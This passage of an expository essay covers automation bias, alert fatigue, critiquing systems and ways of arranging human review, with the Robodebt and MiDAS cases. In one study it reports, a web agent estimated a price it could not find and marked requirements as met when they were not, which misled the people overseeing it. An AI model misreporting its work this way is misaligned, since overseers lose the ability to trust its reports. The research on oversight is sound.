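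Mosier, Skitka and Heers found that pilots were likely to "remember" signs they had expected to see but that were not there. A reviewer who records a reason for agreeing with a program may therefore report, in good faith, a check that never took place. Making pilots formally accountable for their performance had no significant effect in that study. Pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but this may be because careful people are more likely to feel accountable.

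### Radiologists with a wrong suggestion

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes the clearest clinical measurement of how wrong advice affects reviewers, an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms and assigned each to a standard category for how suspicious it looked. Beside each image they saw a category that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the product's credibility, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

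| Readers' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced readers rated more than half of the wrongly labeled images incorrectly. The figures compare wrong advice with right advice, so part of the drop comes from losing useful help, and a comparison with radiologists reading alone would probably show a smaller effect. The readers also knew that their ratings would not affect any patient.

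Their errors were plausible. A radiologist can't spot a rating that is one category off on a scale of suspicion as easily as a physician can spot a tenfold overdose. The intensive care physicians in the simulated ward, by contrast, said they would stop most of the unsafe doses, which were all extreme. The two studies used different tasks and measures, but together they suggest that wrong advice does the most damage when it falls within the range a reviewer would accept anyway.

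Tools that mark suspicious areas on an image can also cause errors of omission. According to *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026), earlier researchers found that wrong prompts from such tools made readers miss cancers they had identified correctly without the tools.

### Trials with language models

Much of the recent research on faulty advice involves large language models, which physicians can consult in ordinary language. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial that compared physicians exposed to erroneous recommendations with physicians who received error-free ones. All of them had been trained in AI and could choose whether to consult the model. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* reports that physicians in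 a randomized trial of this kind showed significant automation bias when the model was wrong, although one would hope to see little under these conditions.

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) measured both the benefit and the harm of a language model's advice. Forty-six physicians gave 736 answers to clinical questions, first without help and then with the advice. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent. When the model was right, physicians who had been wrong adopted its answer 64.3 percent of the time. When the model was wrong, physicians who had been right kept their answer 64.6 percent of the time. In the remaining third or so of those cases, they switched to a wrong answer even though their first answer had shown they knew enough to correct the model.

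Physicians adopted correct advice 77 percent of the time when it came with a supporting citation and 34 percent when it did not. But they resisted only 35 percent of wrong answers with a citation, compared with 92 percent of those without one. Answers with citations may also have differed in other ways, so the citations may not explain the whole gap. The result is still relevant to MYCIN, which could print a rule's author, a justification and a journal reference. These could help a skeptical physician start checking the advice, but could also lead a hurried one to assume that somebody else had already checked it. *Trusting the Tool* reviews earlier research that supports this distinction, finding that explanations can increase over-reliance but that they reduce it when checking the answer is easy compared with solving the problem alone.

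Trials have produced conflicting results on how well training and experience protect people from wrong advice. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a randomized simulation in breast imaging, reports that more training was strongly protective (odds ratio 0.09), but it involved only about 20 residents, who read written descriptions instead of images. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, less experienced physicians improved when they saw a model's list of possible diagnoses, while specialists did not. Biased answers from the model removed much of the improvement. The people with the most to gain from advice thus also seem to be the most exposed to its mistakes. Pilots are a partial exception, since Mosier found in one study that more experienced pilots were more prone to errors of omission.

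In a 2025 study by Küper and colleagues, 223 dermatologists relied more on correct AI advice than on incorrect advice, but their reliance was low overall. The paper on the nurses' experiment contrasts this with its own result and suggests that the people and the task may explain the difference, because the dermatologists were specialists classifying images in their own field.

*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomized trial in which a chatbot assisted with some patients' real consultations and not others. A classifier given the doctors' notes did little better than chance at telling the two groups apart. History-taking, diagnosis, tests and treatment did not differ significantly either. This counts against the fear that doctors simply copy what a model writes. But the researchers did not plant errors, so the trial can't show how the doctors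 would have responded to a wrong assessment.

### From learned models to written rules

Automation bias does not depend on machine learning. The flight planner searched for the shortest route within fixed limits, Skitka's aid displayed messages chosen in advance, and the radiologists' suggestions came from the experimenters. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* summarizes a study by Gaube and colleagues in which people wrote all the advice and the researchers labeled some of it as coming from an AI. Inaccurate advice made physicians significantly less accurate whatever its label. If a learned model can mislead a physician, a rule-based program or a colleague probably can too.

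The size of the effect is much less likely to carry over to a benefits office. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* extrapolates from mammography, chest X-rays and pathology even for ultrasound, because nobody has yet run a comparable experiment there, and benefits work is less like those fields than ultrasound is. The product in Dratsch's study was wrong on 30 percent of the later images, while a mature set of rules may be wrong on 1 percent of cases. People who see errors so rarely may check less than the radiologists did. But a rule tends to fail in the same way every time, so a reviewer who has seen it misjudge a shared household may recognize the next such case.

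*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer to a program more as its advice becomes harder to verify independently. A rule-based system's advice is easier to check if the system shows which rule it applied and which facts it used. A caseworker can compare "household of two" with the file in a few seconds, but a reviewer can't check a learned model's assessment of a mammogram this way. Even when checking is easy, people may not do it. Skitka's students could have checked the gauges faster than a caseworker can check a file, and they still followed most of the wrong instructions.

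Language models also differ from narrow expert systems in that they write fluent prose. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls it plausible that confident prose makes people more likely to accept a language model's errors, but found no study that tested this directly. If it does, the results for language models will overstate the influence of a program that prints a dose and a rule number.

### Too many alerts

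Reviewers can also fail by ignoring good advice. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians diagnosed written cases using their usual resources, either with or without a language model. The median score was 76 percent for physicians with the model and 74 percent for those without it, a difference that chance could easily explain. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it.

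Among rule-based systems, this problem is most visible in drug alerts. *Trusting the Tool* notes that false alarms are a frequent cause of disuse. In hospitals, this is called alert fatigue, where people who see many irrelevant warnings stop paying attention to any of them. A 2006 review by Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues, *Overriding of drug safety alerts in computerized physician order entry*, found that clinicians overrode between 49 and 96 percent of drug safety alerts, depending on the study.

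Incomplete models also produce irrelevant alerts. A rule might display a warning whenever a physician prescribes two drugs that interact. It will then warn about a patient who has taken the pair safely for years under regular blood tests, because none of its conditions refers to the tests. The designer could add that condition, but each exception risks suppressing a warning that somebody needed. Designers who worry more about missing alerts than unnecessary ones will tend to leave the rule broad, which gives physicians more alerts to read.

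A physician who reviews alerts carefully can have the same high override rate as one who dismisses them by habit. Suppose a program shows each of them 1,000 alerts, of which 50 matter, and each overrides 900, or 90 percent. The careful physician reads every alert and acts on the 100 most worrying, which may include all 50 that matter. The other physician acts on 100 more or less at random, which will include only about five of the important ones.

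Physicians may also lack the time to read every alert carefully. Reading the 1,000 alerts at 20 seconds each takes about five and a half hours, or nearly seven minutes for each alert that matters. A physician who skips most of them may be making a similar trade-off to the worker in Lijo's model who spends less time checking when errors are rare. If the hospital could remove half of the irrelevant alerts without losing any important ones, the time per useful alert would fall to three and a half minutes.

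The same physician can show both alert fatigue and automation bias, even though they are opposite failures. Someone who clicks past every drug interaction warning may still assume a prescription is safe when no warning appears, especially if the program seems to warn about everything.

### Loss of skill

Besides affecting single decisions, relying on a program for months or years may erode the knowledge a person needs to review its advice. Pilots worried about this early. Aviation Today argued in 2000 that pilots who sometimes switch off the automation and fly by hand are likely to be better at monitoring it the rest of the time, though it presented this as common sense, not as a finding.

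Direct measurements are rare. The best known comes from *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues, 2025), which examined colonoscopies performed without AI at four Polish centers before and after they introduced an AI tool for spotting polyps. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 percent of these patients before the tool was introduced and 22.4 percent afterward.

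That is a large drop in an ability that matters to patients, and the doctors were experienced. But the study was observational, so it could not rule out changes in the patients or the workload over the same period, as randomly assigning doctors to the tool could have. Unlike most rule-based systems, the tool also searches a moving image on the doctor's behalf. A doctor used to waiting for a marker on the screen may look around less when there is none.

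With a rule-based program, the skill at risk is more likely to be arithmetic or recall. A pharmacist who no longer calculates children's doses may gradually forget what a normal dose looks like for a child of a given weight. Nobody would notice the loss while the program was right, but the pharmacist would begin to miss errors that once seemed obvious, because a quick plausibility check depends on knowing the normal dose.

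Trainees face a different danger, because they may never acquire the skill. Stuart Dreyfus argued that people become experts by dealing with many cases themselves, and someone who has only approved a program's answers has not done that. *Large language models in emergency medicine education* raises this concern for young emergency physicians, who need practice in listing possible diagnoses and deciding which could kill the patient soonest. The warnings it cites about accepting a model's output too early come from opinion papers and surveys. Research on office work gives them some support. *Trusting the Tool* cites a recent finding that people with fluent AI assistance felt they understood the material well but learned the least. A reviewer in that position would approve a wrong answer with confidence, and would have no earlier skill to rely on if the program stopped working.

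## Ways of arranging review so that errors are caught

People who see a program's answer before forming their own tend to stay close to it. One remedy is to have the person answer first and the program check that answer. Other remedies keep the usual order but change what reviewers see, how much time they have, or how the organization finds out what they miss.

### How a critiquing system works

An ordinary expert system takes a description of a problem and produces a solution. A critiquing system, or critic, also takes the user's own solution and produces a comment on it, as Irandoust (2006) explains in *Critiquing systems for decision support*.

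*Engineering expert critics for cooperative systems* (Silverman and Wenig, 1993) describes a design in which a program, called a critic, works out its own answer to the parts of a problem it covers and compares this with a person's plan. It then tests whether each difference is worth an interruption. Suppose a physician enters a patient's details and a plan to give a certain antibiotic. If the physician's choice differs from the program's but is equally suitable, the program displays nothing. If the patient is allergic to the drug, it displays a prewritten message about the conflict. Other critics check the plan directly against rules, such as MYCIN's rule against giving cephalothin for meningitis, without working out their own answer. A spelling checker is a very simple critic of this kind, since it can mark misspelled words without being able to write the text itself.

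Critiquing grew out of consultation programs like MYCIN. In 1983, Curtis Langlotz and Edward Shortliffe published a paper on adapting a consultation system to critique its users' plans. They had noted that a program can make excellent decisions and still not win its users' acceptance. That year, Perry Miller described ATTENDING, a program that critiqued a physician's plan for managing a patient. According to Irandoust, Miller was the first to call such a program a "critic", in 1986. Critiquing is still a recognized form of decision support in medicine. A Canadian health service's glossary entry, Connect Care's *Critiquing*, covers programs that rate how appropriate a clinician's decision is.

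### Why a critic can work with partial knowledge

A program that recommends a treatment has to produce a complete plan, even where its rules cover little. A program that critiques a physician's plan can be useful with far fewer rules. A few rules about allergies will catch some dangerous prescriptions and leave the rest of the plan unchanged. If a case depends on something the rules omit, the program produces no comment and the physician's plan stays as it was.

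TraumaTIQ, a program that critiques plans for treating severe injuries, shows how incomplete a critic's knowledge can be. *Critiquing* (1996) compares its comments on 97 real treatment plans with those of three trauma experts. The program made 70 percent of the comments that at least two experts had made, and 48 percent of those that only one had made. A program that missed three in ten of the agreed points would be a poor substitute for a physician, but when it only critiques a physician's plan, the physician is no worse informed about the points it misses. The percentages do not measure how many unnecessary comments the program made, which matters just as much to a busy trauma team.

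A gap in the knowledge base is this harmless only if it leads the critic to make no comment. If it leads the critic to object to a right answer, the user may abandon that answer. Suppose a program is wrong in 50 cases, and a reviewer who sees its answers before judging the cases corrects 60 percent of them, leaving 20 errors. A person who answers before seeing the program's output and is right 90 percent of the time will get 45 of these cases right and five wrong. If the critic then objects to all 45 right answers and the person abandons a fifth of them, 14 errors remain. If the person abandons a third, 20 errors remain, and the critic has no advantage over showing the program's answer first. In the 2026 trial of language model advice, physicians gave up a right answer about a third of the time after seeing a wrong one.

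A critic's silence can be dangerous because a user may take it as approval. A critic also needs users who can do the task themselves, and it saves them little work. Silverman and Wenig write that critics take "prodigious effort" to build even for limited fields, so they are worth building only for problems that recur often.

The right comment also depends on why the person made the mistake. A physician who knows that kidney function affects a dose but overlooked it needs only a reminder. One who never learned this needs a short lesson and may not be able to judge whether the critic is right.

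### The blood-bank experiments

The most direct tests of critiquing were in a narrow field, identifying antibodies before a blood transfusion. A patient's blood may contain antibodies that would attack donated red cells. A medical technologist mixes the patient's serum with test cells of known types and works out from the pattern of reactions which antibodies are present. *Empirical evaluation of the transfusion medicine tutor* reports that many students and laboratory staff find this seriously difficult, especially when the antibodies are weak or several are present.

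Stephanie Guerlain, Philip Smith and colleagues compared two ways of using a computer for this task. *Dealing with brittleness in the design of expert systems for immunohematology*, an older paper, describes their pilot study with 32 certified technologists. In one version, the program completed parts of the analysis when the technologist asked it to. In the other, the technologists did the analysis themselves while the program checked for mistakes and pointed them out. Technologists made 29 percent more errors with the first version than with the second.

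This supports critiquing over automatic help, but a relative figure can make a small difference seem large. An increase from seven errors to nine is also about 29 percent. The study compared the two designs only with each other, so it doesn't show whether either was better than no program.

*The antibody identification assistant (AIDA)* (1995) reports an experiment that compared technologists who used a critic with technologists who had no decision support, on four cases. The critic's users made significantly fewer misdiagnoses (p < 0.000005). According to a fuller report in 1999, they made none on three of the four cases.

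The program's knowledge did not fully cover the remaining case. The critic's users did better there too, but the 1995 paper calls the improvement only a "trend", which normally means that chance could explain it. The experiments are therefore strong evidence that a critic catches human errors where its knowledge is good, but much weaker evidence that people can resist a critic where its knowledge is poor. The argument for reviewing an incomplete model depends most on the second finding.

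Guerlain and colleagues offer a plausible reason to expect some resistance to the computer's errors when technologists do the analysis themselves. People using a partly automated system often fail to recover from its faulty reasoning, but these technologists can check the computer's reasoning against their own, and they receive each comment at the step it concerns.

### Designing the person and the machine together

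Critiquing was one answer to a broader complaint about expert systems. David Woods, a psychologist then at the Westinghouse research center, argued in 1985 that designers were building a machine expert first and finding a job for the user afterward. Woods's *Cognitive Technologies* describes a typical session, in which the user starts the program, answers its questions, receives a solution, perhaps asks for an explanation, and then accepts or overrides the solution. The user gathers data and filters out bad answers but has little part in the reasoning.

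MYCIN's consultations largely followed this pattern, and Woods cites the program's 1979 evaluation as an example of judging a system by whether its answers are usually right. In another project from the period, designers suggested letting physicians enter facts they thought important, even if the program never used them, so that the physicians would accept its answers more readily. Such a feature would hide the model's gaps from the physicians who were supposed to notice them.

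The arrangement also puts the user in what Woods calls a double bind. The user is responsible for the outcome and has the authority in principle to override the program, but in practice can only accept or reject its answer. If the penalty for wrongly overriding the program is high, the user may never override it. Other users may reject every answer. A physician who refers a patient to a human specialist usually avoids this problem, because the specialist takes over both the decision and the responsibility for it.

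Filtering is also hard to do well when the reviewer has not followed the program's reasoning. Woods quotes a description of an engineer whose circuit-design program completes a layout except for five wires. The engineer does not know why the program put the other parts where it did, so has to rethink the whole problem to place those five.

Woods proposed designing the person and the machine as a single "joint cognitive system" and judging it by their combined performance, which should be better than either could achieve alone. Pooled experiments have since shown that people working with AI on average fail to meet this standard. Under Woods's approach, designers would begin by finding out where people go wrong in a task. If people settle on one explanation too early, a program that announces its own explanation may make this worse, and a display that helps them explore alternatives may be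 better.

Woods drew on studies of how computer specialists advise other people. In the unsatisfactory sessions, the adviser asked for particular facts, thought the matter over and announced a solution, often to a narrower problem than the one the person had. In the better ones, adviser and user worked out together what the problem was. Woods concluded that a good adviser must be able to answer questions such as what would happen if the user took a certain action, and what side effects it would have. In McCarthy's cholera example, a physician who could have asked MYCIN what would happen to the patient during two weeks of tetracycline would have learned either about the fatal loss of fluid or that the program could not answer.

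The paper analyzes a hypothetical program, and Woods left readers to judge how many real programs resembled it. He recommended two ways forward, critics and graphic displays. The displays show users the state of the problem and the likely consequences of their plans.

### Recording a judgment before seeing the advice

An organization can get some of the benefit of a critic without building one by hiding the program's recommendation until the reviewer has recorded an answer. The reviewer then cannot start from the program's answer, and any disagreement between reviewer and program is on record.

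Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, argues that people can effectively review AI systems that write and test software only if they form their own judgment before seeing the system's. The paper cites experiments by Buçinca and colleagues in which people relied less on wrong advice when they had to form a judgment before seeing it. Ghanem suggests checking the share of decisions with a judgment recorded in advance and how often that judgment differs from the machine's. Organizations can also use the recorded judgments to estimate how often their staff would be wrong without the program, an estimate most of them lack.

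Reviewers who give their own answer before seeing the system's advice may still change their minds. In the language model trial, the physicians who abandoned about a third of their right answers had all answered before they saw the advice. Requiring reviewers to answer first works better if those who switch must also name the fact that justifies the change.

The main drawback of requiring reviewers to judge a case before seeing the system's advice is the time it takes, since they do the whole task on every case. The requirement also removes the benefit of good early advice, which helped British general practitioners in one trial and kept pilots from overlooking headwinds in the flight-planning experiment. Woods objected that a person who solves the problem and then compares answers merely duplicates the machine's work, when each might have contributed something different. An organization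 could limit these drawbacks by requiring a prior judgment only for high-stakes decisions or for a random sample of cases.

### Explanations that expose assumptions

An explanation helps a reviewer if it reveals a premise that the reviewer can check. "This household qualifies because its income is below the limit" mostly restates the result. "The calculation assumes two people in the household and no income from the lodger" gives a caseworker two facts to compare with the file. US law on medical software also takes account of whether a professional can independently review the basis for a recommendation.

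Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, tested displays of this kind in three studies, each with 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company. The studies used Magentic-UI, an AI agent that carries out tasks on the web and records each step. Magentic-UI is not a rule-based expert system, but its users must also decide whether to accept an answer they did not work out themselves.

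The first study used the ordinary display, a long list of steps with summaries. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended in a wrong answer. In six of those, the agent failed to find the youth price and estimated it. Three of the six participants noticed this, but none of the three found the correct answer.

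The researchers then tried three shorter summaries. Participants recognized 39 percent of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52 percent with a cited text summary, and 65 percent with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks differed between summaries, which may explain some of the difference. Several participants said they accepted a wrong answer because the agent's overall process looked reasonable, although it had carried out one step incorrectly.

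For the last study, the researchers built a new display that combined the requirements and assumptions with links to the evidence. Each participant judged four answers with the new display and four with a version of the old one. Half of the answers were wrong.

| | Old display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments | 35 of 48 | 37 of 48 |
| Average time when participants recognized a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
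| Average confidence when they accepted a wrong answer (scale of 1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

Participants found errors about 15 percent faster, but a difference of two correct judgments in 48 is no real evidence of better accuracy. They also became more confident in the wrong answers they accepted. The researchers suspect this was because of the green check marks, which appeared beside a requirement whenever the agent had recorded it as met, even if it had not been. The samples were small, and participants could search the web themselves, which may have narrowed the gap between the displays.

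A rule-based system can avoid some of this trouble by showing the rule and the facts it used, but it can list only what the model represents. One participant in the last study said they could check particular facts but not whether the agent's search was complete. A caseworker who confirms every premise on the screen may feel certain of the result yet not ask about a second job that no premise mentions.

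Explanations also have a commercial cost. Woods had met developers who worried about showing users the chain of rules behind an answer, because a competitor could collect enough chains to build a similar product.

### Warnings outside the tested range

A program can also warn its user when a case differs from those its builders tested. For example, a dosing program tested on adults weighing 45 to 120 kilograms can check each new patient's age and weight against those limits and print a warning beside the dose for a child. Such a check would have helped with the cholera case, because MYCIN did not cover cholera. Woods wrote in 1985 that very little was known about how well people recognize such cases unaided.

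But the comparison covers only properties that the model represents, so a patient of ordinary age and weight with an unlisted genetic trait would pass every test. A patient can also be within the limits on every property but have a combination of values that the builders never tested.

These warnings can add to alert fatigue. Suppose a program checks 12 unrelated properties, and each is outside the tested range in 1 percent of patients. About 11 percent of patients (1 − 0.99¹²) would then trigger at least one warning. Wider limits would reduce that share but let more unfamiliar cases through without a warning. A sensible compromise is to withhold the recommendation when one of the few properties known to make it unsafe is out of range, so that reviewers do not have another warning to dismiss.

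### Planted errors

An organization can estimate its reviewers' catch rate by planting wrong recommendations in their work and counting how many they correct. Because it knows which ones are wrong, it does not have to audit thousands of approvals to find them. If reviewers correct 30 of 50 planted errors, the estimated catch rate is 60 percent, plus or minus about 14 percentage points.

Planted errors may also make people more attentive. Ghanem cites work by Parasuraman and Manzey showing that even experts become less vigilant when automation is reliably right and recover when its reliability varies. In an example from Lijo's model of checking, 1 percent of drafts are wrong, and the worker spends about 50 seconds on each draft and catches 15 percent of the errors. If the employer plants enough errors to double the error rate, and penalizes missing a planted error as heavily as missing a real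 one, the worker spends a little over four minutes on each draft and catches 58 percent. Each additional error caught therefore requires several more minutes of work on each of hundreds of sound drafts.

Planted errors make a useful test only to the extent that they are realistic. A hospital that plants tenfold overdoses will get an excellent score but won't learn whether its reviewers catch plausible errors. Ghanem proposes measuring this by dividing the reviewers' miss rate on the machine's own errors by their miss rate on errors planted independently. A ratio of 1 means the planted errors are a fair test. In the breast-screening example from Strigini and colleagues, the ratio is about 1.8, so a hospital that tested its readers only by removing marks at random would badly overestimate how well they catch the machine's errors. To calculate the ratio, the organization has to find a good number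 of the machine's real errors, which requires some of the auditing that planting was meant to avoid.

Someone must also remove every planted error before it takes effect. A clinic needs a second barrier, such as a pharmacy with a list of the false prescriptions, and any that it misses could injure a patient. Where no reliable barrier exists, reviewers can work through planted errors in a separate exercise, but they will probably look harder if they know it is a test.

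### Enough time, and where to spend it

None of these measures will help a reviewer who has ten seconds for a ten-minute task. Ghanem says reviewers should have more time than a competent reviewer needs, and recommends tracking typical review times and queue length. In Ghanem's view, a reviewer who never overrides a machine with a known error rate is not reviewing. These conditions come from an argument about design, and Ghanem has not tested them together in a working organization.

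No agency can check everything thoroughly, so software that directs reviewers to the most likely errors might save a lot of time. Chohlas-Wood (2026), in *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI*, estimates the saving for SNAP, the American food assistance program. From October 2027, states must pay part of the cost of benefits if their overpayments and underpayments add up to 6 percent or more of total benefits. States can reduce errors by having an experienced worker check a case after the caseworker's decision but before any money goes out.

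The study simulates three ways of directing these checks, using federal records of errors auditors found in 2024. In the first, a statistical model ranks cases by risk, and the reviewer searches chosen parts of each case, such as earned income. In the second, a language model reads the file and flags specific discrepancies, such as wages that differ from the pay stub. The third combines the two: reviewers check flags in the riskiest cases first, then search cases without flags. The flags are much like a critic's comments in that they concern a decision a person has already made, but here a second person acts on them.

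Of the 27 jurisdictions that started at or above the threshold, risk ranking brought 25 below it, flags alone 19, and the combination 26. Where both risk ranking and the combination succeeded, ranking alone typically took about seven times as much review time as the combination.

Much of that advantage follows from the simulation's assumptions. A reviewer is assumed to need five minutes to check a flag, 80 percent of flags are real errors, and the reviewer corrects 80 percent of those. Each corrected error therefore takes 5 ÷ (0.8 × 0.8), or about eight minutes. An ordinary search is assumed to take ten minutes for each part of a case and to find an existing error half the time. If one part in five contains an error, each correction takes 10 ÷ (0.2 × 0.5), or 100 minutes. Chohlas-Wood varied the assumptions one at a time, and the combination kept its advantage in most cases, but nobody has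 yet shown that a language model can flag these errors so reliably. The simulation also assumes that false flags never lead reviewers to change a correct payment to a wrong one, and that reviewers do not become less careful as they get used to the flags.

Like any model of the case, flags cannot account for facts missing from the file. If an applicant has not mentioned a job, the software has nothing to compare, so the simulation treats such errors as undetectable. In Massachusetts, reviewers ran out of detectable errors while the state was still above the threshold. The number of jurisdictions that flags alone could bring below the threshold ranged from 14 to all 27, depending on which errors the study assumed the software could detect.

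Flags can also lead reviewers to stop too early. In the combined arrangement, reviewers check only the flags in a case, so they can catch a small discrepancy and miss a larger error in the same file. This is one reason the District of Columbia was the only jurisdiction to stay above the threshold. It needed to eliminate about 57 percent of its errors by value, and the combined reviews eliminated 55 percent.

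## When a rule-based system should act without human review

Reviewers cost money, and a program whose error rate is below the break-even point does better without them. A program acting alone also works quickly, applies the same rule to everyone and can record each step. Governments have found these advantages attractive, especially for checking benefit payments. Robodebt in Australia and MiDAS in Michigan acted with little or no review, and both went badly wrong. Both systems spread a person's total wages evenly over time to estimate when the person had earned them.

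### Robodebt

Australians on income support report their earnings every fortnight, and their payment depends on what they earned in that fortnight. From July 2015 to November 2019, the Department of Human Services used an automated process to check these reports against tax records. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) describes the steps. The process divided a person's employment income for the year evenly across 26 fortnights. If this average was higher than the earnings reported for a fortnight, the department invited the person to show that the report was accurate. If the person could not do so or did not reply, the department demanded repayment.

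Suppose a benefit pays A$500 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar above A$150 earned in that fortnight. A woman works for half the year at A$2,000 a fortnight and claims nothing. She then loses her job, claims the benefit for 13 fortnights, truthfully reports no earnings and receives A$6,500. The program treats her A$26,000 in earnings for the year as A$1,000 a fortnight, which would have entitled her to only A$75 a fortnight. It therefore finds an overpayment of A$425 in each of the 13 fortnights, or A$5,525 in all, although she owes nothing.

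Averaging gives the right answer for someone who earns the same amount all year, but people often claim benefits because their earnings have changed. *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, an article in The Conversation whose author wrote an expert report for the royal commission on the scheme, adds that students are especially likely to have uneven earnings over a tax year, because it does not coincide with the academic year.

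In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026), the Federal Court of Australia found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people. The government had recovered about A$751 million from some 381,000 of them, but later canceled the debts and promised to repay the money. A 2021 settlement provided about A$112 million, and in June 2026 the court approved another A$475 million in compensation. The judge noted many documented deaths connected to the debts.

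These figures cover debts that had no proper legal basis. They do not give an error rate, because some of the people with these debts may really have been overpaid. The royal commission concluded only that the results were "frequently inaccurate".

### MiDAS

The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) claimed that people owed money and also found them guilty of fraud. It made the fraud findings automatically from October 2013 to August 2015, using logic trees, which are branching sequences of if-then rules. According to Justia's summary of *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023), a federal appeal, the system found fraud when people failed to return a questionnaire or chose certain answers to its multiple-choice questions.

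Many of the suspicions came from wages that employers had reported for a whole quarter. The agency divided the total among the weeks, a practice that Bridge Michigan calls "income spreading". Suppose a man earns $1,300 a week for five weeks, loses his job, and collects $300 a week in benefits for the other eight weeks of the quarter. His employer reports $6,500. Spread over 13 weeks, this comes to $500 a week, so he appears to have hidden wages in all eight weeks of his claim. The agency sends a questionnaire to his old address, and when he does not reply, the program finds fraud. He now owes the $2,400 he received plus a penalty of four times that amount, a total of $12,000 before interest.

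The figures above are invented, but the penalty and the outdated addresses are real. Kohl's *Automated Stategraft* describes both, along with the case of a disabled veteran who had collected $8,946 in benefits and faced $43,846 in penalties. Some findings concerned claims from six or more years earlier.

Replying did not always help. According to the Michigan Supreme Court's opinion in *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), the agency told Grant Bauserman in December 2014 that he owed $19,910. He protested on time, but the agency took his tax refund the following June. In September 2015 it accepted that he had been eligible for the benefits, declared its findings "null and void" and returned the money.

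The error rate most often quoted for MiDAS is 93 percent. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) shows that this figure came from a check of only some of the 53,633 fraud cases the system had flagged. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the final results. The agency reviewed 62,784 fraud findings that people had not appealed and reversed about 70 percent of them. It reversed 85 percent of the 40,195 made by the computer alone and 44 percent of the 22,589 in cases the computer had referred to an investigator.

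The agency said that in most cases where a fraud finding was reversed, people had received benefits they were not entitled to but had not intended to commit fraud. The program could therefore correctly identify an overpayment and still wrongly label it fraud, because an unreturned questionnaire is very poor evidence of intent.

The review of fraud findings covered 49,910 people. By February 2019, Michigan had refunded more than $20.8 million to nearly 40,000 residents and was still looking for about 500 others (State of Michigan, *State seeks help to reach those due unemployment insurance fraud refunds*, 2019). A further $20 million settlement covered about 3,000 people (Carr, *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*, 2024). The group was so small because a court ruling excluded anyone from whom the agency had first collected money before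 March 9, 2015 (State of Michigan, *Settlement of civil rights class action alleging false accusations of unemployment fraud*, 2022).

### Would a reviewer have prevented the harm?

IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* quotes the conclusion of Australia's royal commission that "removing the human element" was a key factor in the harm. The Michigan figures seem to support this, since the agency reversed findings about half as often when an investigator had been involved. But the cases that went to an investigator may have differed from the others to begin with, so we can't tell from this comparison how much the investigators helped.

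Even when an investigator was involved, 44 percent of the findings were reversed. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's interim announcement, *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), helps to explain why. By May 2017 the agency had reviewed 14,454 cases with some staff involvement and reversed 6,872. In 72 percent of those reversals, the original finding was based on wages averaged over a quarter. Staff had apparently accepted the same assumption as the program. Another 15 percent came after the agency contacted the claimant and learned something new, which suggests that contacting claimants earlier would have prevented some of the errors.

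A reviewer could have helped only by collecting facts that the program lacked or by refusing to apply its rule. An Australian caseworker told to accept averaged income would have confirmed the woman's A$5,525 debt, but one who had to see her payslips first would have found that she owed nothing. Reviewing all 433,000 people's debts would have been worthwhile if caseworkers had to see payslips, but not otherwise. At an assumed A$100 a case, the reviews would have cost about A$43 million, less than a tenth of the compensation approved in 2026.

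Both systems involved one person who knew the facts, the benefit recipient, but that person had to disprove the program's conclusion, sometimes by finding records from years before. The agencies treated silence as confirmation, though it might equally have meant that a letter had gone to the wrong address.

Robodebt also had a legal flaw that no review of individual cases could correct. Australian law required the department to work out entitlement from a person's income in the relevant fortnight, so averaged income alone could not establish a debt, even when it gave the right amount. A lawyer examining the rule before the scheme began could have stopped it. Lawyers at the Department of Social Services had advised in 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with the legislation, but the proposal sent to a Cabinet committee in March 2015 did not mention averaging.

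A later outside review did not stop the scheme either. In April 2017 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, concluded that the scheme was operating lawfully. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that an official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman during that investigation. A person reviewing a rule can fail because they lack relevant information, just as a person reviewing a single case can.

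### When overriding a formula does harm

The best evidence against human review comes from research on prediction. In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the American psychologist Paul Meehl compared clinical prediction, in which an expert weighs information about a person and forms a judgment, with statistical prediction, in which a formula or table derived from earlier cases produces the answer. He examined about 20 studies on questions such as who would succeed in training or break the conditions of parole. In nearly all of them, the formula predicted at least as well as the experts.

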